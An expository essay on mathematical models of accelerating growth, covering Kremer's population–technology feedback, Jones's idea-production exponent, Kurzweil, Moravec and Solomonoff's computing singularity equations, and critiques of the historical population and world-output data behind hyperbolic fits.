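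Losses can stop y from becoming infinite, but to do so from every starting level they have to grow with y at least as steeply as the feedback does. A contributor to an online collection of *comments on Vinge's Singularity* argued that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", since nothing works perfectly. But if a fixed share of y wears out each year, y shrinks only when it starts below a certain level. Above that level it still becomes infinite, though later. Roodman twice simulated an economy with depreciation, changing only the starting level of technology, capital and skills, from 0.03107 to 0.03117. The economy that started lower never escaped poverty, and the other exploded around the year 1800.

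### More people, more ideas, more people

The best-known model of this kind is the economist Michael Kremer's, from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It combines Malthus's idea that the available technology limits population with the idea that more people make more inventions. Technology is nonrival, meaning one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

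With land fixed and set equal to 1, output is

Y = A·p^α

where A is technology, p is population and α is less than 1, because more people on the same land produce less each. Income per head is therefore A·p^(α−1). Kremer assumes that population adjusts at once to keep income at a subsistence level ȳ, which gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so technology grows in proportion to the number of people:

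A′/A = g·p

According to the population equation, p grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as A in proportional terms. Hence p′/p = g·p/(1−α), or

p′ = [g/(1−α)]·p²

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. Kremer takes one third as a generous estimate of 1−α, the share of land in production. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. When the population doubles, there are twice as many inventors, so technology improves twice as fast and the population's growth rate doubles too.

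China and India were both populous and poor for a long time, which could be raised as an objection. Kremer replies that technology crosses borders. Belgium is rich although it invented little of what it uses, and it can use technologies invented by at least as many people as Zaire can. In the model, income stays at subsistence while population grows, so even if poverty makes people less inventive, inventiveness per person stays the same.

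Kremer finds that the simple model fits most of history but not recent decades, when population growth levelled off. He therefore also considers a version in which population takes time to adjust, so technology can improve faster than population grows, which raises income per head. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, population growth eventually falls. The feedback then weakens because extra output no longer leads to a larger population.

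### How much old knowledge helps with new knowledge

Kremer's research equation assumes that a given number of people always raises technology by the same percentage. The economist Charles Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, uses a more general form. For a fixed research effort it is

A′ = g·A^φ

The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. It is negative if people find the obvious ideas first, so that each new idea is harder to find. The equation is the same as Roodman's, with φ = 1 + B, so the growth rate is constant if φ = 1, rises over time if φ is greater than 1, and falls if φ is less than 1. In the table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 3% a year.

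| φ | A after 30 years | A after 60 years | Amount added per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | falls | falls |
| 0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | constant | falls |
| ½ | 2.1 | 3.6 | rises | falls |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.0 | rises | constant |
| 1½ | 3.3 | 100 | rises | rises; infinite A in year 67 |
| 2 | 10 | none | rises | rises; infinite A in year 33 |

When φ = ½, researchers add more knowledge each year than the year before, but the growth rate still falls towards zero. A positive φ means only that existing knowledge helps to create new knowledge, so it does not guarantee a rising growth rate.

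The value of φ depends on how one measures knowledge. Since φ − 1 is the same as B, replacing A by A^k divides φ − 1 by k. With k = 2, a φ of 0 becomes ½ and a φ of ½ becomes ¾, but a φ of 1 stays at 1, and no value crosses 1. Other changes of scale do move the threshold. For example, the logarithm of a technology with φ = 1 grows linearly, which corresponds to φ = 0.

So far we have assumed that research effort is constant. Jones shows that if the number of researchers instead grows at a rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of A settles at n/(1−φ), where the growing number of researchers just offsets the growing difficulty of research. With n = 1% and φ = ½, knowledge grows by 2% a year. Steady growth then doesn't require φ to be exactly 1, but it lasts only as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

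The threshold is lower if technology causes research effort to grow. Kremer put Jones's equation into the population model and found that population growth then rises as p to the power 1 − (1−α)(1−φ). At φ = 0, with land's share (1−α) at one third, the power is about ⅔, so the blow-up still occurs. It disappears only when φ falls to −2, or to −9 in a version with capital and a land share of one tenth. Roodman also finds a threshold of −9 in a model with four inputs and a one-tenth share for natural resources, and puts the value implied by American research data at about −3. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find, provided that the extra output continues to fund or feed more researchers.

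### Feedback through computers

Kurzweil applied similar equations to computing. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), computing power V is proportional to the world's knowledge W of how to build computers, and W grows in proportion to V. This gives W′ = cW, an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then multiplies the right-hand side by the resources that people devote to computing, which grow exponentially with time:

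W′ = c·e^(at)·W

The solution is a double exponential,

W = W₀·exp[(c/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

The growth rate c·e^(at) rises forever, but it depends only on time. In hyperbolic growth, the rate depends on the level already reached, so it rises faster as doublings come faster, and y becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's second exponential, the rise in the growth rate itself, is also fairly slow. If the doubling time of computing power fell from three years to one over some ninety years, the growth rate rose by about 1.2% a year. At that pace, the doubling time would take nearly sixty more years to fall to six months.

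This equation is Jones's with φ = 1 and an exponentially growing number of researchers. The first models of idea-driven growth essentially assumed φ = 1. Jones rejected that assumption because American growth rates stayed fairly stable in the twentieth century while research effort increased. Kurzweil adopted it because the growth rate of computing power seemed to rise. Both could be right, because Jones was describing the American economy and Kurzweil was describing computing power.

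Sandberg questions the assumption that computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of knowledge, W. The appendix attributes economic growth to technology, so the resources should depend on W. If they grow as any positive power of W, W becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil concedes that this also happens in the equation W′ = W^a when a is above 1, but finds infinite knowledge "hard to imagine" given finite matter and energy.

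Kurzweil also proposes a feedback that stays just below this limit. If a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, then W′ = W + W·ln W, which again gives double-exponential growth. Under the engineer Robert Metcalfe's rule, a network's total value grows with the square of its size, so W′ = W² and W becomes infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil considers that rule overstated, because the internet does not become twice as valuable to a user when it doubles in size.

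In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) explored how narrow the margin is between growth that stays finite at every date and growth that becomes infinite in finite time. He solved x′ = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1, and found a blow-up at t = n. An exponent of 1.01 therefore delays the blow-up to t = 100 but does not remove it. The equation x′ = x(1 + ln x) gives x = exp(e^t − 1), which is finite at every date. Squaring the bracket gives x = exp(t/(1−t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

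Adding up the doubling times shows why. With logarithmic feedback, the growth rate rises roughly in step with the number of past doublings, so successive doublings take times in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. That sum has no limit, so infinitely many doublings can't fit into a finite period. If the logarithm is squared, they can, because the times are in proportion to 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64 times the first doubling time. The economist Ronald Lee's population model, which Kremer adapted, has the same feedback between people and technology but makes technology's growth rate depend on the logarithm of population, so it produces double-exponential growth with no blow-up date. Jones points out that the logarithmic form serves to make the equations solvable, so we can learn little about the world from the absence of a blow-up date.

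In an earlier note, Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that V = e^W. People working alone add knowledge at a steady pace, which makes speed grow exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers contribute in proportion to their speed, W′ = 1 + V, and

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

which is infinite at t = 0. Long before that date, the curve is almost identical to e^t. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every two years. Fourteen years before the blow-up, speed is then less than 1% above the simple exponential, and nine years before, about 5%. No record of past computer speeds would be precise enough to reveal the difference in time. Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but slower-growing functions such as V =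 e^√W still led to a blow-up.

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had modelled the stage after machines reach human ability in computer science. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Spending R on machines enlarges the community, and the community improves the hardware:

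c′ = R·x

x′/x = a·c

Solomonoff sets a = (ln 2)/4, so that the original community alone would double x every four years. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

c′ = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term leads to a blow-up for any positive R. When R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff puts the blow-up 4.62 years away for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Exact integration makes each time about a tenth of a year shorter. Spending never rises in the model, and most of the acceleration comes from falling prices, so reducing spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

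The hardware equation assumes φ = 1. If improvements get harder, so that x′ = a·c·x^φ with φ below 1, the blow-up still occurs for every φ above zero, and growth is exponential at φ = 0. The threshold for blow-up is lower than 1 because, as in Kremer's model, better technology supplies more researchers, here by making them cheaper to build.

### Whether steady growth needs an explanation

In Roodman's growth model, acceleration is normal and steady growth needs explaining. Many people assume the opposite because output per head in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. In the model, output depends on technology, capital, population and skills, and society reinvests part of its output in all of them. If depreciation and fixed natural resources are ignored, doubling every input quadruples output, because doubling capital, population and skills doubles output and doubling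 technology doubles it again. Society then has four times as much output to reinvest in stocks that are only twice as large, so growth rates double.

If technology becomes harder to improve, the feedback is weaker, but the growth rate stays constant only if the forces balance exactly. Otherwise, it either rises without limit or falls until the inputs merely depreciate. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this because technology and population grow at constant rates set outside the model. Roodman concludes that such models produce constant growth only when the economist assumes it.

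More than twenty years earlier, Jones (1998) made a related point in *Population and Ideas*. He observes that every growth model contains a linear equation of the form "the change in X is proportional to X", and that theorists should justify it convincingly. Setting φ = 1 gives the linear equation without justifying it. Some economists keep φ = 1 and let the number of products grow with population, so that research effort per product stays constant. Jones replies that this requires the number of products to grow exactly in proportion to population, which is a second coincidence in addition to φ = 1.

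He attributes this to biology, since people reproduce in proportion to their number. If φ is below 1 and population grows at a constant rate n, knowledge grows at the rate n/(1−φ). In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) states the general result that long-run growth equals the degree of increasing returns times the growth rate of research effort.

Population growth is the most natural source of steady growth that anyone has proposed, though it explains less than it seems to. Reproduction makes population growth proportional to population, but the proportion depends on birth and death rates, which change as people get richer. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. The comparison is imperfect because Americans also use ideas from elsewhere, and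 Jones stresses that the relevant population is that of all the countries contributing to research.

Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since the Second World War to growing scale. The remaining 80% comes from longer schooling and a larger share of workers in research, neither of which can rise forever. On this account, the steady 1.7% growth combines a lasting source with several temporary ones that happened to add up to a nearly constant rate.

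Roodman seems right that two centuries of steady growth are weak evidence for a law of steady growth, but that doesn't make acceleration the normal state. Jones's equation gives a falling growth rate if φ is below 1 and the population stops growing, and Roodman allows that the steady period may be a transition to slower growth.

### Infinite output and the limits of a model

The obvious objection to a model with a blow-up date is that nothing real becomes infinite. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, developed this into a rule for choosing models. Knowledge may not become infinite at a finite date in the future, nor start from zero at a finite date in the past. Only φ = 1 meets both conditions, because values above 1 violate the first and values below 1 violate the second. At φ = 0, for instance, a stock of knowledge that now grows by 3% a year would have been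 zero 33 years ago.

Sandberg replies that a model can describe the present and the near future well without holding for all time. He treats a blow-up as the point where the model stops applying, as Solomonoff did with the infinities in his own equations. Rejecting a model because it cannot hold for all time would also rule out exponential growth in anything that needs material resources. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows that.

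The reply is a convincing defence of fitting such curves to the past, but it helps much less with forecasts, which depend on how early the model fails. Suppose y is 1 today and its growth rate is 3% × y × (1 − y/K), which is hyperbolic growth with a ceiling at K. The growth rate peaks when y is half of K. If the ceiling is ten times the present level, the peak is 7.5% a year, a rate some countries have matched while catching up with richer ones. If it is a thousand times the present level, the peak is 750% a year. The feedback is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to estimate K.

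Solomonoff's essay shows how easy it is to rely too heavily on the last stretch of a curve. Solomonoff concedes that "infinity is a bit high" but suggests that the scientific community could at least grow a hundredfold in the 11 years. In the equations, c reaches 100 only about six weeks before the blow-up, when the price of computing halves every two weeks. Even the hundredfold figure therefore depends on the equations holding almost to the end.

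The infinity also depends on treating time as continuous, as Alessandro Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) show in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* for models in which new things arise from combinations of old ones. If growth happens in steps of fixed length, the quantity is finite at every date, but it still grows very fast. With B = 1, a starting growth rate of 3% and yearly steps, y is 12 in year 33, when the continuous curve becomes infinite, and passes a million in year 40.

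Other models describe what might replace the hyperbolic phase. Rein Taagepera's model, which Sandberg summarises, adds nonrenewable resources to population and technology. Growth is hyperbolic at first, but if resources run short, population levels off and probably declines. If population becomes large while resources remain, its growth becomes double-exponential. In a model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, growth ends in collapse unless innovation removes the current resource limit, and the time between innovations has to keep shrinking. Roodman reads the infinity in his own projection as "directional". He thinks output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy may destroy something it depends on and collapse.

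Theory cannot settle which of these is likely, and even proving that B is positive would reveal little about timing. With B = 0.01 and 3% growth, the blow-up is more than 3,300 years away, and after output doubles, the growth rate has risen only to 3.02%. The size of B has to be estimated from data. In Kremer's model, B describes a feedback loop that depends on births, so a value estimated from the centuries when extra food led to more people may not apply once that link is gone.

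## World population: the hyperbolic fits and the data behind them

World population is the cleanest test of whether growth rates have risen through history, because it is measured on a ratio scale and formulas can be checked against later counts. The most famous hyperbolic formula gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

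### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began *Doomsday* with the way biologists model animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate and form coalitions. In the limit, the whole population acts as one player in a game against nature. Each additional person could then make the others safer and better fed, so the growth rate would rise with the number of people.

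To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that looked like copies of others. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical gap between formula and estimate was about 7%, and the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The scale effect B is the reciprocal of the exponent, about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the blow-up. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday.

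They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the populations known by his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. These results are less impressive as a share of the time then left, since the errors are about a quarter of it for the first two and a seventh for Napoleon. Charlemagne also had no figures for world population. Later scholars supplied them, some with firm ideas about how populations grow that may have influenced their estimates.

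It is hard to tell how seriously the authors meant the date, and Kremer took it for a joke. But they concluded from the curve that policy had to cut the birth rate by about half to keep population constant. They expected their great-great-grandchildren to "be squeezed to death" rather than starve, since technology had always made it possible to feed people.

The table compares the formula with later counts. The counts up to 1990 come from Kremer's series, with 1975 interpolated between 1970 and 1980. The figure for 2000 is a rounded one that DeLong (1998) gave for the time when he was writing. For 2023, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses the World Bank's count. The population in 2020 was slightly smaller.

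| Year | Formula, billions | Count, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | about 4.05 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | about 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 |

In 1975 and 1990, world population was higher than the doomsday equation predicted, even though growth had stopped accelerating by the 1970s. By Kremer's figures, population grew 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s, while the equation required 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.4%. The surge of the 1950s and 1960s kept the total above the curve for another two decades, so in 1990 the totals alone would have suggested that the equation's predictions were slightly low. From 1990 to 2023 growth averaged about 1.25% a year, whereas the equation required 14% a year by 2020.

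Population could never have followed the curve to the end, because it would have had to double in three and a half years, which is less time than a child takes to grow up. Yakovenko therefore argues that hyperbolic growth has to break down once its time scale gets as short as a human life. This explains why the curve had to fail eventually, but not why growth peaked at 2% a year. The US population grew considerably faster in the 1820s, when immigration was still small, than the world population ever has.

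Kremer's explanation, that people have fewer children as they get richer, fits better. When wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children. More schooling, better-paid work for women and changes in what parents and children give each other also lower the number of children people have. Kremer stresses that wars and epidemics had pushed population below its trend before, but that higher income did so in recent decades.

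### Kremer's million years

Kremer extended the test back to 1,000,000 BC, on the grounds that *Homo erectus* already made tools. His series covers 38 dates, starting with 125,000 people and reaching 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 5.3 billion in 1990. The oldest figures come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Those from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most later ones come from the United Nations.

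Kremer then regressed the growth rate in each of the 37 intervals on the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more growth a year (standard error 0.026). The intercept was close to zero, as predicted by the model in which people invent in proportion to their number. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Two other sets of population estimates gave nearly the same slope, and a third gave 0.82.

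This regression assumes B = 1. When Kremer estimated the exponent instead, he got 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, using data up to 1960 and giving longer intervals more weight. Three variants with other weights or end dates gave 0.91, 1.03 and 1.43. Kremer advised taking the estimates "with a grain of salt", because a wide range of exponents fitted almost equally well. All four are far above zero, so each implies a blow-up. Starting from the 2% growth of the mid-1960s, the blow-up would come after 35 years with an exponent of 1.43 and after 55 years with an exponent of 0.91.

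The good fit comes mostly from the last few centuries. Before 1700, no interval in the series has growth above 0.25% a year, so the first million years form a small cluster in the corner of the graph. Two observations, from 1700 and the 1960s, are nearly enough to reproduce the exponent B. Between those dates, population rose fivefold and its growth rate sixfold, which gives a B of about 1.1.

In comments on his paper *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel noted that a hypothetical population with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards would also produce a B significantly above zero. A positive B over the whole period is therefore consistent with either a long acceleration or a single change around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman objected that Kremer had also tested whether the regression's errors were independent. When a model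 has the wrong shape, they usually aren't. Kremer's tests do give some protection against this problem, but they depend on the same early figures.

A better test leaves out the modern rise. Garfinkel fitted the equation to the figures from 10,000 BC onwards, adding one date at a time, and found that B was indistinguishable from zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Giving longer intervals more weight made B positive for most of the period, but this result depended on one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC, in which population supposedly grew from 4 to 5 million.

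The problem is visible in Kremer's series without any regression. Population growth averaged 0.083% a year between 3000 BC and AD 1 and 0.061% between AD 1 and 1500, although the second period began with twelve times as many people. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it should have been many times higher in the second period.

Garfinkel's interval excludes B = 1 but includes 0.4, which also leads to a blow-up date. Garfinkel agreed with Roodman that whether B is positive matters more than whether it equals 1. The figures before 1700 are compatible with both exponential growth and slower hyperbolic growth.

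Kremer also has evidence that does not depend on the modern rise. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people make more inventions, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans restored contact, and it had. Around 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked boomerangs and bone needles, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. Kremer puts the probability of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24.

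This is good evidence that isolation and small populations hold technology back, but weaker evidence for Kremer's equation, because the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model also matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if growth rises by about 3.35 percentage points per billion people, six times what the regression found. It then predicts a density of only 0.056 in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate.

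### One curve or several

Later authors got better fits by dividing history into periods. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, plots the reciprocal of population, 1/N, which falls in a straight line when B = 1. Nielsen finds three straight stretches, from 10,000 to 500 BC, from AD 500 to 1200 and from 1400 to 1950, which together cover 89% of the past 12,000 years. Nielsen concludes that growth was hyperbolic nearly all the time, that there was never a take-off from stagnation and that the Industrial Revolution did not boost population.

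But these lines reach zero, which implies an infinite population, at different dates. Dividing Nielsen's constants gives 103 BC for the first line, 2013 for the second and 2037 for the third. A demographer in 500 BC with these data and this method would have predicted an infinite population within four centuries. Instead, growth fell from 0.25% a year to 0.07% by AD 500. If the ancient figures are right, the doomsday forecast had already failed once, long before rising incomes could have been the cause.

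Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, divides the same 12,000 years differently. Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC, doubling roughly every 1,900 years. The growth rate then rose slowly with population, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700, growth switched to a much steeper curve, which soon became hyperbolic and would have reached infinity in 2030. Yakovenko stresses that von Foerster and colleagues were wrong to apply this last curve to all of history.

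The table shows the growth rate each fit implies at world populations of 100 million and one billion, where the fit covers the period in question. The world had about 100 million people around 500 BC and a billion in the early nineteenth century.

| Fit | Period | Growth at 100 million people | Growth at 1 billion people | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | AD 1 to 1950s | – | 0.52% | 2026 |
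| Kremer, B = 1 | 1,000,000 BC to 1990 | 0.05% | 0.52% | none given |
| Nielsen, first line | 10,000 to 500 BC | 0.22% | – | 103 BC |
| Nielsen, third line | 1400 to 1950 | – | 0.45% | 2037 |
| Yakovenko, first curve | 10,000 BC to 1700 | 0.045% | – | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, second curve | 1700 to 2000 | – | 0.55% | 2030 |

The fits agree closely for the nineteenth century but differ by a factor of almost five for 500 BC. Nielsen and Yakovenko disagree even on whether growth sped up or slowed down over the following two thousand years. Both fit the data closely because both change the curve's constants where the data would otherwise depart from it.

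They also disagree about industry. Yakovenko attributes the switch around 1700 to fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. This is rather weak evidence, since any two quantities that grow with population will rise together. The timing also fits poorly, because the two curves cross in 1693 and Garfinkel notes that coal did not matter much to growth until the nineteenth century.

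The date of 2030 is less firm than it looks. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whose work Yakovenko discusses, had data up to 2000 and tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as blow-up years. All three gave a decent fit with slightly different exponents. Yakovenko prefers 2030 because it also suits the years since 2000, once a further term bends the curve away from infinity:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here C is 263 billion person-years. The formula predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, whereas the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. The fall is steep because the formula is symmetrical around the peak, which makes the population in 2062 equal to that in 1998. The formula does not account for births or ages. The population in 2023 was already 98% of the predicted maximum, so the forecast can be checked soon.

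### Where the early figures come from

Nielsen calls the data since AD 1 "exceptionally good", because independent estimates for the years from 400 to 1850 lie within 10% of their average. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane doubts that the estimates are independent. His *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) examines the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, on which Kremer relied. McEvedy, a psychiatrist by profession, and Jones were open about their methods and half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled the figures out of the sky".

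McEvedy and Jones say in their atlas that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and no evidence for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, yet they give figures for both. Their figures for Burma go back to 400 BC, but the evidence consists of a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. They give Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900 because they thought the two countries were similar. For 35% of countries, they assumed the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. In a world total, independent errors would partly cancel out, but errors carried over from one country's estimate to another's do not.

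A good reconstruction of past population needs detailed records. For England, historians started from the reliable census of 1841 and worked backwards using counts of births and deaths, but could get only as far as 1541. No country held a modern census before the late eighteenth century. Estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact once ranged from 1.2 to 18 million, and later work narrowed the range only to 1.2 to 6.1 million.

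McEvedy and Jones preferred their own figure for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they believed everyone accepted, which is the most damaging detail for a study of growth rates. They also wanted to stay close to earlier estimates, so they partly created the agreement that impressed Nielsen. Changing the dataset does not necessarily help, because Yakovenko's figures before 1800 come from the HYDE database, which also draws on the atlas.

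Kremer had considered this danger and argued that it made the test harder to pass, since smoothing towards an exponential hides any acceleration. That is a fair defence against the charge that the result was built into the atlas's data, but the figures are still guesses. Garfinkel found that the problem was worse further back. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

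Whether growth sped up after AD 1 depends on such guesses. If there were 170 million people in AD 1, population grew 0.037% a year over the previous ten thousand years and 0.061% a year over the next fifteen hundred, so growth sped up. If the number was one and a half times as large, 255 million, the rates are 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slowed down. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, thought an error of this size was quite possible and accepted that it removes one of the data points in favour of continuous acceleration.

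Garfinkel also looked for better evidence in archaeology. Researchers count radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and human bones, correct for those that have decayed or disappeared, and infer that periods with more remains had more people. In most of the published graphs, including some for China, population rises sharply within a few thousand years, often when intensive farming begins, and then levels off or declines. This does not look much like a smooth hyperbola. But Garfinkel relied on the graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own, and he thought there was about a one-third chance that such data are useless for this question.

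Christiano was more sceptical. When people take up farming, they also change how they live and what they leave behind, so a jump in the number of remains may not mean a jump in the number of people. This makes the method least reliable in the periods that matter most. He also argued that the data are a poor test of the shape of growth, because populations fluctuate a lot and two exponentials joined at a freely chosen date can fit well even when the underlying process was continuous. In the graphs, the joins also come at different dates in different regions. Christiano thought that only the Chinese series might count as evidence by itself, and that even it was compatible with continuous acceleration, allowing for noise.

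Because the early data are so weak, conclusions about long-run growth depend heavily on prior beliefs. Christiano starts from a continuous, noisy acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate eras, each with its own growth rate. Garfinkel gives more weight to economic historians, most of whom see the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth works. He doubts that one equation could describe foraging, farming and industrial societies. Both agree that poor data should make people less certain, but Christiano thinks this hardly changes the case for acceleration, because he did not base it on the disputed centuries.

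All sides agree that population growth rose from about 0.3% a year in the early eighteenth century to 2% in the 1960s. This growth was superexponential, but it covered only a little over two doublings of population. It can also be explained without assuming that a larger population speeds up growth by producing more inventions. In the demographic transition, death rates fall before birth rates do, so growth speeds up for a while and then slows down. Yakovenko notes that the rise since 1700 and the recent slowdown fit this pattern.

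### What population says about technology

Even perfect population counts would be evidence of accelerating progress only if population tracked technology. It may have done so fairly well before industrialisation. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) examines the theory that better technology raised incomes only temporarily and in the long run produced a larger population that was hardly richer. In Kremer's model, population grows at a fixed multiple of technology's growth rate, so if one rate rises, the other does too.

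But population can also grow without much invention. After Europeans reached the Americas, maize and potatoes spread to China, where farmers could plant them on land too poor for rice or wheat. Garfinkel cites estimates that Chinese income per head fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, while population rose strongly. The new crops could count as technology, since ships had to carry them across an ocean, but they were largely a one-time gain. Fitting a curve to population means treating that gain as part of a law of growth.

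Once incomes rise and births fall, population growth no longer tracks technological progress. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) describes thousands of years in which living standards barely changed while technology and population grew, followed by a dramatic rise in consumption per person within two centuries. After that, better technology can slow population growth by making people richer. The failure of the doomsday equation is therefore not evidence that technology has stopped accelerating. A shrinking population would not be direct evidence of that either, though it could affect progress indirectly by reducing the number of potential researchers.

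The part of the curve that fits well is also limited as evidence about technology, because population counts become reliable at about the time when population stops being a good measure of it. Kremer notes that the growth of income per head rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, so by then technology was already raising incomes as well as population.

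## World output: one accelerating curve or a few jumps

Once richer people began to have fewer children, population no longer reflected what technology could do. Gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices, rises with incomes as well as population. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth has halved since its peak in 1968, but GWP still doubled between 2000 and 2019. Researchers have read the long history of GWP either as one curve whose growth rate climbs with the level of output, or as long stretches of steady growth with a few jumps between them.

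### Output in the year 1

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers estimate it by multiplying estimated population by estimated income per head. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), only Angus Maddison and J. Bradford DeLong have attempted this over the long run with something close to the best available methods.

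Maddison, an economic historian, published figures for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and several later dates. His unit is the 1990 "international dollar", which adjusts for price differences between countries, and he put bare subsistence at $400 per person a year. Much of the series before 1820 rests on assumed growth rates. In one version, Maddison assumed that from 1500 to 1820 income per head stayed constant in Asia and Africa, and grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe and by 0.2% a year in Western Europe. For population before 1500, he drew heavily on the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, as Kremer did.

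In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, DeLong (1998) estimated world output over the past million years. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per head was higher, with each extra percentage point of population growth corresponding to about $1,165 of extra income. DeLong assumed that the same relationship held earlier and used it to estimate incomes from Kremer's population growth rates. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from a period when people were escaping Malthusian poverty and may not apply to the ages when they were stuck in it. Maddison's later figures also differ from DeLong's results. They show income per head falling from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000 and then rising to $566 by 1500, whereas DeLong's method puts most of the rise between the years 1 and 1000.

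This disagreement affects the shape of the whole curve less than one might expect. In one version of DeLong's series, income per head roughly doubles between one million BC and 1800, while population rises 7,200-fold. Growth in GWP before 1800 therefore comes almost entirely from population growth, so the early GWP figures share every weakness of the early population figures and are not independent evidence.

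New research has changed the later figures too. Felice, in *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, reports that European income per head in 1500 was probably above $1,000, compared with Maddison's estimate of $771. If so, Europe grew faster in the late Middle Ages than Maddison thought, and more slowly from 1500 to 1800, in the run-up to the Industrial Revolution.

Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* observes that, by Maddison's figures, a Roman living in Italy in the year 1 was slightly richer than the average Malawian today and slightly poorer than the average Madagascan. The comparison is hard to interpret because even a poor Malawian can sometimes buy antibiotics or a mobile phone, which the richest Roman could not.

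### What a dollar buys when the goods are new

To compare output in two years, statisticians value both years' goods at the same prices. This works for wheat but not for antibiotics, which nobody could buy in 1800. Maddison valued past output at recent prices and did not correct for the narrower range of goods then available. DeLong remarks that he would be extremely unhappy if he kept his income but could not spend it on anything invented since 1800, yet Maddison's method would show no loss.

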